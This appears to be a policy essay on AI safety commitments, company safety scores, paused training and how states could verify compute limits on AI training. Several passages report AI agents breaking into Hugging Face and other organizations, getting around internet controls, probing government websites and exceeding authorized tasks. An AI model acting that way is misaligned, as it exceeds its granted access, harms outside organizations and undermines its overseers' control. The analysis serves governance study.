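On 25 September 2026 the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement committed both countries to talks but to no particular restraint, so either could take part fully while training models of any size.

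#### The White House accord

Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence four days later. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is also not an international agreement, since the US government is the only government involved. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, although Microsoft had joined the Seoul commitments.

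Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three steps. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that they are committed to this whether or not the law requires it, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

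Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after checking different things. Counting rules in arms control raise the same problem, although the accord contains nothing to count.

### Scoring companies against their promises

The most detailed comparison of what companies promised and what they did covers an earlier set of White House commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4. The version for companies that joined in September applied to models more powerful than the company's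 own best. A company that never built such a model could argue that it had almost no obligations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on wording from the commitments. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 decisions. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. They agreed on 363 decisions, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

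The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. Averages for the eight promises varied more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
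| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them can run the model. The paper gives two averages for this promise because its text and tables give different scores to Palantir, a data analysis company. The average is 17 percent with the text's score of zero and 23 percent with the tables' score of 100, and the promise ranks last in both cases.

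The highest average, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is also misleading. Half of the companies made no models that generate such content, and they received full scores because the promise did not apply to them. Without those scores, the overall average falls from 53 to about 50 percent. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent on marking, still the best result for any promise.

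The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. Downs and colleagues make the same argument about treaties. The scores cannot test this explanation, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies also have a commercial reason to do this, since it advertises their models.

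#### The newest safety index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent evidence but a broader scope. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and an optional company survey. The institute converted their letter grades into a score, counting a C as 2.0 and a B as 3.0.

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). Meta received a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the winter edition, OpenAI had fallen from a C+ and xAI and DeepSeek from a D, while Meta had risen from a D. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns keeping very capable systems under control.

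Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and xAI missed a D− by 0.05, so small differences in score can change a grade. The grades are also expert opinions about good practice, so a company could keep every promise it made and still get a poor grade for promising too little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and at least two of the reviewers lead advocacy groups, which is a reason to read the grades alongside the evidence in the full report.

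The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds. This finding depends much less on opinion, since anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

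### What disclosure can show

When a company promises to publish something, anyone can check whether it did. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with published policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, so at least eight had not done so.

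A published framework shows what a company says it will do, but not whether staff follow it. For promises about internal conduct, the missing evidence can make a company look more or less compliant than it is. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when a company had not done something or had done it without saying so. Suppose 12 of the 16 companies run a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights, but only two describe it in public. The researchers would give 14 zeros, ten of them to companies that had kept their promise. It is quite plausible that companies would keep security measures private, since a detailed description could help a thief.

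High scores can also be wrong, because the researchers accepted a company's own statement as enough for a point and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Still, Wang and colleagues did not accept everything the companies claimed. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave it no credit because they required sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

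Promises made to a particular recipient are easier to check, because the recipient knows whether it got anything even if the company publishes nothing. In 2023 four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute this access.

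An honest company can wrongly report that it kept its commitments if it doesn't know what its AI systems have done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If asked on 17 July whether its agents had stayed within their limits, OpenAI could have said yes in good faith and been wrong. Missile inspectors rarely face this problem because a government normally knows how many warheads it has loaded.

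Public disclosure is strong evidence that a company has published what it promised, moderate evidence that it has started a programme, and weak evidence that the programme works. The accord's outside auditors could provide better evidence of whether programmes work if their findings became public, but they are to report to each company's own board.

### Pauses without a binding promise

After weakening their pledges to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in 2026. These pauses look like de facto observance, but they qualify only if each company stopped the activity its old pledge covered, in the circumstances the pledge described.

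#### Anthropic

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause training if its models' capabilities outran the safeguards the policy required. It dropped that promise in a new version, effective 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

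The new condition resembles Lavrov's because restraint depends on what a rival does and the company alone judges whether the condition holds. Outsiders would find it even harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure a lead.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

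The pause followed failures in testing, whereas the old pledge applied when capability crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The pause was also narrower, because Anthropic stopped only the environments it considered riskier, while the pledge concerned the training of a model as a whole. To call the pause observance of the dropped pledge, an assessor would need evidence that Anthropic stopped because it had found a capability threshold crossed without the required safeguards. Otherwise, the pause is better described as a response to an accident, which a company with no pledge might also have made.

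#### OpenAI

OpenAI is a harder case because its own rules came closer to requiring what it did. Its Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities, with Critical as the highest level. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

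On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

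Another pause followed within the month. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet controls on 20 September, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as a web browser. Press Trust of India linked this pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

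| | Circumstance | What stopped | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old pledge | Capability outruns required safeguards | Training | Safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Models had broken into real organizations | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks later |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A model reaches the Critical level | Its further development | OpenAI specifies safeguards |
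| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hugging Face attack; possible Critical capability | Some work on Astra, some reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agents got around controls | Training, evaluation and use with tools for the most capable models | OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |

The August pause on Astra fits the framework fairly well, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level but had not yet confirmed it. The framework was still OpenAI's policy, though, so the company was at least partly keeping a current promise rather than one it had dropped. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning fits less well, because OpenAI announced it as part of its response to the Hugging Face attack. The September pause was the broadest, and its stated cause was a failure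 to contain an agent, which the company would have had to fix under any policy.

It is also unclear how much the companies gave up. A company that pauses an unsafe training environment may lose little if it had to rebuild the environment anyway, much as Reagan gave up little by retiring two old submarines in 1986. OpenAI seems to have given up more when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision reported by The Wall Street Journal. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks. But a model that exceeds its authority is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI may have shelved it out of commercial caution.

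Outsiders know about all these pauses mainly from the companies' announcements. Nobody published a measurement of how much training stopped, and the companies decided for themselves when to restart. The 2026 pauses show that a developer may stop work without a binding promise when something has visibly gone wrong. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger that has not yet caused an incident, which is the situation the old pledges were meant to cover.

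### Meta and the EU code

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, which is voluntary. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta rejected only the code. The Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

Signing affects how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the measures in the code, and the Commission concentrates on whether it has carried them out. A company that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more requests for information. Both face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so its maximum fine would be close to $5 billion.

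Meta's refusal therefore doesn't show that it has broken the law or intends to. An assessor would have to check what Meta has done about each of the Act's duties. If Meta evaluated its models and reported incidents much as the code prescribes, it would be following the code without having accepted it. If it did less, it might still comply with the Act, provided Kaplan is right that the code demands more than the law.

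Signatures have been a poor guide to how the index's reviewers judge a company's safety practices:

| Company | Joined at Seoul, 2024 | Signed EU code by August 2025 | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes, as Google | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | No | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | No | 0.88 |
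| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | 0.33 |

The top three companies in the index signed both documents, but so did Mistral, which came last. Meta came fourth and improved its grade in the year after it refused to sign the code. The index does not measure compliance with the code, and nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but whether Meta and Mistral signed is not a reliable guide to their practices.

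Meta's reason for refusing the code is less clear. It signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, which no regulator enforces, but not the code, which the Commission would have used to judge it. This suggests that Meta objected to supervision. But the code is also far more detailed than the other two documents, so Meta may simply have objected to its contents, as Kaplan claimed.

To escape the Act itself, Meta would have to keep its models out of the EU. It has already done something like this with its Llama 4 models, which can process images as well as text. Their licence grants no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, although both may use products that others build with the models. A company can therefore avoid a rule by leaving a market, without notifying any government or changing how it trains its models.

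## Checking limits on AI development

Suppose two governments agreed that nobody under their control would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. Two long studies describe how they could check each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) covers rules on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. It is a working paper, written mostly at the American research institute RAND and published without peer review. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheating party is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and roughly estimates how long each method would take to develop.

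### Four things to check

Both studies start from declarations, as New START did. Each operator of large data centres would report in confidence which chips it owns and what it ran on them. Baker and colleagues then give the inspectors four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared work happened as described.
2. Confirm that this work obeys the rule.
3. Confirm that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
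4. Confirm that the state has no large undeclared data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one.

For a cap on training compute, the second task is mostly addition once the first is done, but the third and fourth are much harder. A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so doing three of the tasks well does not make up for doing the other badly.

### The six layers

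Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks. The last column gives Scher and Thiergart's view of similar methods.

| Layer | What it measures | Cooperation it needs | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip ran, in records the chip signs | Chips whose security both sides trust | Probably hackable today; may require new chips | 2–4 years for reporting a chip's location |
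| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices inside data centres | Unsolved problems; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | 2–5 years |
| Analog sensors, with re-running | Power use and other physical signs, compared with declared work | Sensors, training records and a computer cluster both sides trust | Unsolved problems | 1–5 years for re-running |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees report | Best with regular, protected contact | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear | Likely to be effective |
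| Interviews | Slips and contradictions in employees' accounts | Access to staff | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear | Likely to be effective |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal | None | In use already; effectiveness unclear | Under a year for satellite images |

#### Chips that report on themselves

Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a record of everything the chip runs. Confidential Computing seals data so that only an agreed program can read it, so inspectors could test a model without being able to copy it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

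This layer gives the fullest view of what a chip did. But the chips sit in the suspected party's buildings, and hardware security has a mixed record at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory, so a serious flaw could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 AI chips would cost $120 billion.

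Reporting a chip's location is a more modest use. Servers around the world send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip has not moved to another continent, though not which building it is in. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine can then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think a separate secure processor, sealed in a box with the AI chip, could make this check possible sooner than a redesigned chip. They estimate one or two years to develop it and another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips.

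#### Devices around the chips

Taps and sensors don't rely on the suspect's own chips, and both sides can examine them before installation. A tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts look for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. Sensors record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Accurate accounting might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

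Re-running tests whether a declared training run really happened:

1. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings it used in between.
2. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. On a cluster that both sides trust, they load the model as it stood at the start of an interval and repeat the training.
4. They compare the result with the copy saved at the end of the interval. The two should match closely.

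Inspectors need much less computing power than the original run used. As with missile inspections, though, a random sample is less likely to catch a few false intervals than widespread cheating. Some forgeries might also pass the comparison, so Baker and colleagues would add tests for them.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors would add up the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time, a method both studies call compute accounting. The comparison is complicated because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The undeclared third may be legitimate repetition or hidden work, and inspectors can't tell which from the total alone.

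*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method that tries to avoid another weak point, the need for a processor that both sides trust. The method would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a cluster, and an operator could use the fingerprint as evidence that no undeclared work ran there. It covers the first and third tasks, but finding undeclared clusters would require other methods.

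#### People

Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254, and these lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. A programme could offer informers rewards and anonymity, and inspectors could meet staff regularly so that a meeting doesn't single anyone out.

These methods also protect the technical ones, because tampering with chips or sensors requires accomplices. They are least reliable against a small, carefully vetted team, which could become even smaller if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

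### Making a limit visible

Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors with enough access need little new technology. They could start with a register of who owns each AI chip and where it is, then count chips in person, install cameras and watch the exits. Scher and Thiergart think all of this could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors who could read all the code would also learn quickly what the chips were doing, but model weights and code may be among a government's most valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between checking and secrecy in arms control.

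One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, which they rate as highly feasible within a year, would let inspectors check how a data centre is used without seeing its code. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Operators would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors would check the network equipment and leave cameras to detect any later changes.

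Suppose the limit lets each pod send 10 megabytes a second, and a model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each. One full update would be 200 gigabytes and take more than five hours to leave the pod, and a large run needs many thousands of updates. A single pod could train alone, but even with 128 of the newest Nvidia chips it would take about 14 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The limits could also block legitimate uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video. Researchers are developing ways to train with much less communication between sites, so pods that are too poorly connected to train a model together today may be able to do so later.

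### What would survive a party's exit

If a state left the agreement, its rivals would lose some of these methods at once:

| Method | After the exit |
|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Continue, though the state may hide more |
| Outside estimates of power capacity | Continue, with fewer official documents to check them against |
| Chip supply records | Continue for foreign suppliers; much weaker for domestic production |
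| National intelligence | Continues |
| Whistleblowers | May still come forward, but without protected contact |
| Inspections, cameras and interviews | End |
| Chips' reports, taps and sensors | End |
| Re-running of training records | Ends for new work |
| Connection limits | May stay in place, but nobody can confirm it |

A limit on training concerns what chips are doing, but the methods that show this end when a state leaves the agreement. The remaining methods mostly show where the chips are and how many there might be.

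Chips that need a licence to run are a possible exception. If an outside authority had to renew the licence, a state that left the agreement could have its data centres slow down or stop, unless it bypassed the licence check. New START gave neither side such power over the other's missiles, and a government might refuse to buy or install these chips to avoid giving outsiders that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

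The chip register would remain useful for a while, like the last New START declarations, but would probably go out of date faster. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. If a state's total capacity grew at that rate, the register would omit three quarters of it after 14 months.

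### Watching data centres from outside

Epoch AI already estimates the size of data centres without inspection rights. A rack of the newest AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most large sites therefore have rows of cooling units outdoors or on the roof, usually with backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. As Epoch's *Methodology* explains, analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers inside use.

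Analysts estimated that a Google building in Nebraska had 210.5 MW of cooling, based on its seven cooling towers with two fans each. This almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Such estimates can be far off if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook the coolers for a different type and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Analysts judged Building 1 operational in June 2025 because coloured smears in a satellite image showed its cooling fans turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above its towers, which indicated that it was still running. Building 4 had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not judge it operational until May, when its fans were turning and cars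 were parked outside. By August three buildings were running, with about 170 MW and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records an earlier estimate of 184 MW.

The analysts also used company statements and a local government notice, neither of which a state hiding something would publish. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a site is running, but a rival government is unlikely to let anyone fly drones past its data centres.

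In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database deliberately leaves out most older sites and can miss sites below about 100 MW. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch measures this coverage against a total based on chip sales. In January 2026, it calculated from financial reports and analysts' estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Sales records can therefore show roughly how many chips exist even when nobody knows where they all are. The difference between the two databases comes largely from Epoch's choice of which sites to include, so it is not evidence of secret data centres.

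### From megawatts to a training threshold

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 MW. In November only one tracked site was larger, the 1,037 MW Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle. Suppose an observer knows only the 946 MW and assumes 1.4 kW for each chip with its share of other equipment, and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Then:

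- 946,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 676,000 chips
- 676,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (2.7 × 10²⁰) ≈ 370,000 seconds, or a little over four days

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a company filing that lists about 440,000 processors. Each accounts for about 2.15 kW, so the observer overestimated the number of chips and underestimated their speed. Epoch puts the site's peak at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format common in AI training. A training run at 35 percent of that peak would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a day and a half. A treaty would need a rule for whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a more precise one.

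Either way, the observer knows only what the site could do. The power figure is a capacity, and the computers may draw less. Colossus 2 also has three users, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, and may run many separate jobs at once. A satellite image would look much the same whether the chips were training one very large model or answering questions from the public. A complete shutdown is easier to detect because the fans stop and the site cools, so an outsider could check a promise to switch off a data centre much more easily than a promise to stay below a threshold.

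The site's speed also makes compute accounting difficult. At 35 percent of its peak, Colossus 2 could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year:

| Threshold | Time to reach it using the whole site | Share of the site's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 hours | 0.04% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 days | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 15 days | 4% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 150 days | 41% |

The operator would have to explain about 99.6 percent of the site's capacity for the year to show by accounting alone that nobody had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors could account for only 95 percent, the rest would be enough for 12 forbidden runs. Baker and colleagues say that taps and sensors suit rules under which a small undeclared share does not matter much. A cap of 10²⁶ is not such a rule at a site of this size, though a cap of 10²⁸ might be. Connection limits would help more here, because unexplained work spread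 over separate pods could not easily add up to one large run.

As computing sites grow, any fixed threshold becomes harder to check. The largest site on record in September 2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed almost 17 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on the same assumptions.

### Launchers, warheads and training runs

Data centres, like missile launchers, are large, slow to build and visible from space. Satellites cannot show the training inside them, just as they cannot show the warheads on a missile. If a state left an AI agreement, its rivals would therefore have a fair idea of its capacity but little direct evidence of how it was using that capacity. Russia put the United States in much the same position in 2023.

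An analyst learns less from counting data centres than from counting missile launchers. Missiles of a known type can carry a known maximum number of warheads, but the amount of training a data centre can do grows for as long as its chips run. To keep an independent site from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, a treaty would have to limit it to about 1,800 of the chips in Colossus 2, or roughly 4 MW. Few governments would accept that, because data centres of every size, unlike missile silos, have civilian uses.

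Inspections of warheads and of AI training also differ in timing. An extra warhead stays on its missile until somebody removes it, so an inspector who arrives a month later can still find it. A training run that takes a day and a half may be over before inspectors set out, and it leaves a file that its owner can copy or move in secret. But if the operator kept honest records, inspectors could re-run parts of the training years later, whereas a count of today's warheads does not show how many a missile carried last year. Inspectors of an AI limit would therefore depend more on complete records than on surprise visits.

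Location matters less for AI training than for missiles, because a company can rent chips in another country. Counting the data centres on a state's territory may therefore miss training that its companies do elsewhere. Baker and colleagues conclude that every state with large AI data centres would have to take part.

### The dispute over feasibility

Scher and Thiergart say that checking many AI agreements is "likely feasible" even if governments need it very soon, although they also say that most of the methods they describe need years of development. They expect inspections to substitute for the missing technology. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the near future, warning that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. Both studies therefore make a case for verification between governments that cooperate a great deal, and both discuss the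 main objections, which concern a government that cooperates less.

#### Small and dispersed sites

A state could hide AI development by building data centres underground or under water, or by spreading one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart accept much of this. They think a search for secret buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not make it the main part of a verification system. Clusters of 5,000 chips might be large enough to combine for one training run, so inspectors might have to watch quite small clusters.

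They propose tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for buildings. Baker and colleagues add that hiding a site creates witnesses. For example, few companies know how to build data centres under water, and their employees could reveal the project.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among cloud providers with splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting threshold. Banks can look for that pattern because the money passes through them, and cloud providers could do the same. A state that owns its chips needs no provider, so no intermediary would see the pattern.

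These answers are fairly strong while an agreement is in force. After a country leaves, chip tracking inside its borders ends and the search for buildings becomes much more important, although Scher and Thiergart consider it the less reliable method.

#### Secret chips

Inspectors may not know about every chip. Scher and Thiergart reply that fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, using specialized machines that governments can also track. They think an agreement could probably prevent secret chip production for years. Existing chips are a bigger problem, because nobody registered them when they were sold.

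Memory supplies offer another outside check, because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. This is good evidence that a secret programme could not match the leading companies' total computing power, but much weaker evidence that it would stay below a threshold, since one percent of the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 was about 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days at 35 percent of peak speed.

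Which chips an agreement covers also matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce compute thresholds, considers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether a state could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement. It assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that might determine whether a government lets inspectors in.

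#### Capability gained after training

A threshold on initial training misses later improvements, because developers can train a finished model further or let it use more computing power on each answer. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of the initial training run is only a rough guide to danger and is unlikely to remain sufficient. They chose this measure partly because nobody yet knows how to write a precise rule against dangerous development.

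If governments agreed on better rules, some of the methods could enforce them. Inspectors with training records could check the data a developer used and test the finished model for dangerous abilities, although such tests are still unreliable, according to both studies. Connection limits would be of little use because they allow a model that has already become dangerous to run normally.

Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough for governments to prepare defences before others catch up. They do not claim that it could hold back a given capability forever, since chips and algorithms keep improving. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checks on research itself, which would cover some improvements that a training threshold misses. It also acknowledges that publishing such methods could help evaders.

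## Whether a party could leave an AI agreement and still keep its limits

No treaty limiting AI training is known to exist, so there are no past cases to show what a state would do after leaving one. Such a treaty doesn't seem close, either. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the new US–China talks might produce a way to report incidents, but did not expect comprehensive rules on AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

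Researchers have written draft treaties, though, and a draft has exit terms that one can test.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want governments to adopt something like it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would do the daily work.

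The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may see all the code and data and allow only techniques on an approved list. Further training of a finished model has its own ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. An 8-bit operation counts as a full one, because the total is the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

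Every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. Parties have 120 days to gather these clusters. After that, they must update a register of them every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors cannot tell what a facility's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

A party may leave on 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events as in New START. But during those 12 months it must send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, to places the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the others may still take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These actions can include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes.

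A state that left on these terms would stay below 10²⁴ FLOP because it no longer had the machines, so nobody would need it to promise restraint. The largest cluster it could keep, 16 H100s, would need about two years to reach that total.

It is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its data centres in order to leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and give North Korea as the example. A state that refused would break the agreement during its notice period and then become a non-party with its chips intact. For that state, whether to go on keeping the limits would be a real choice:

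| Duty in the draft | Could the state keep it alone? | Could others tell? |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, through its own laws | Only from spies and informers |
| Joint approval of runs above 10²² FLOP | No, because it takes foreign inspectors | They would know it had ended |
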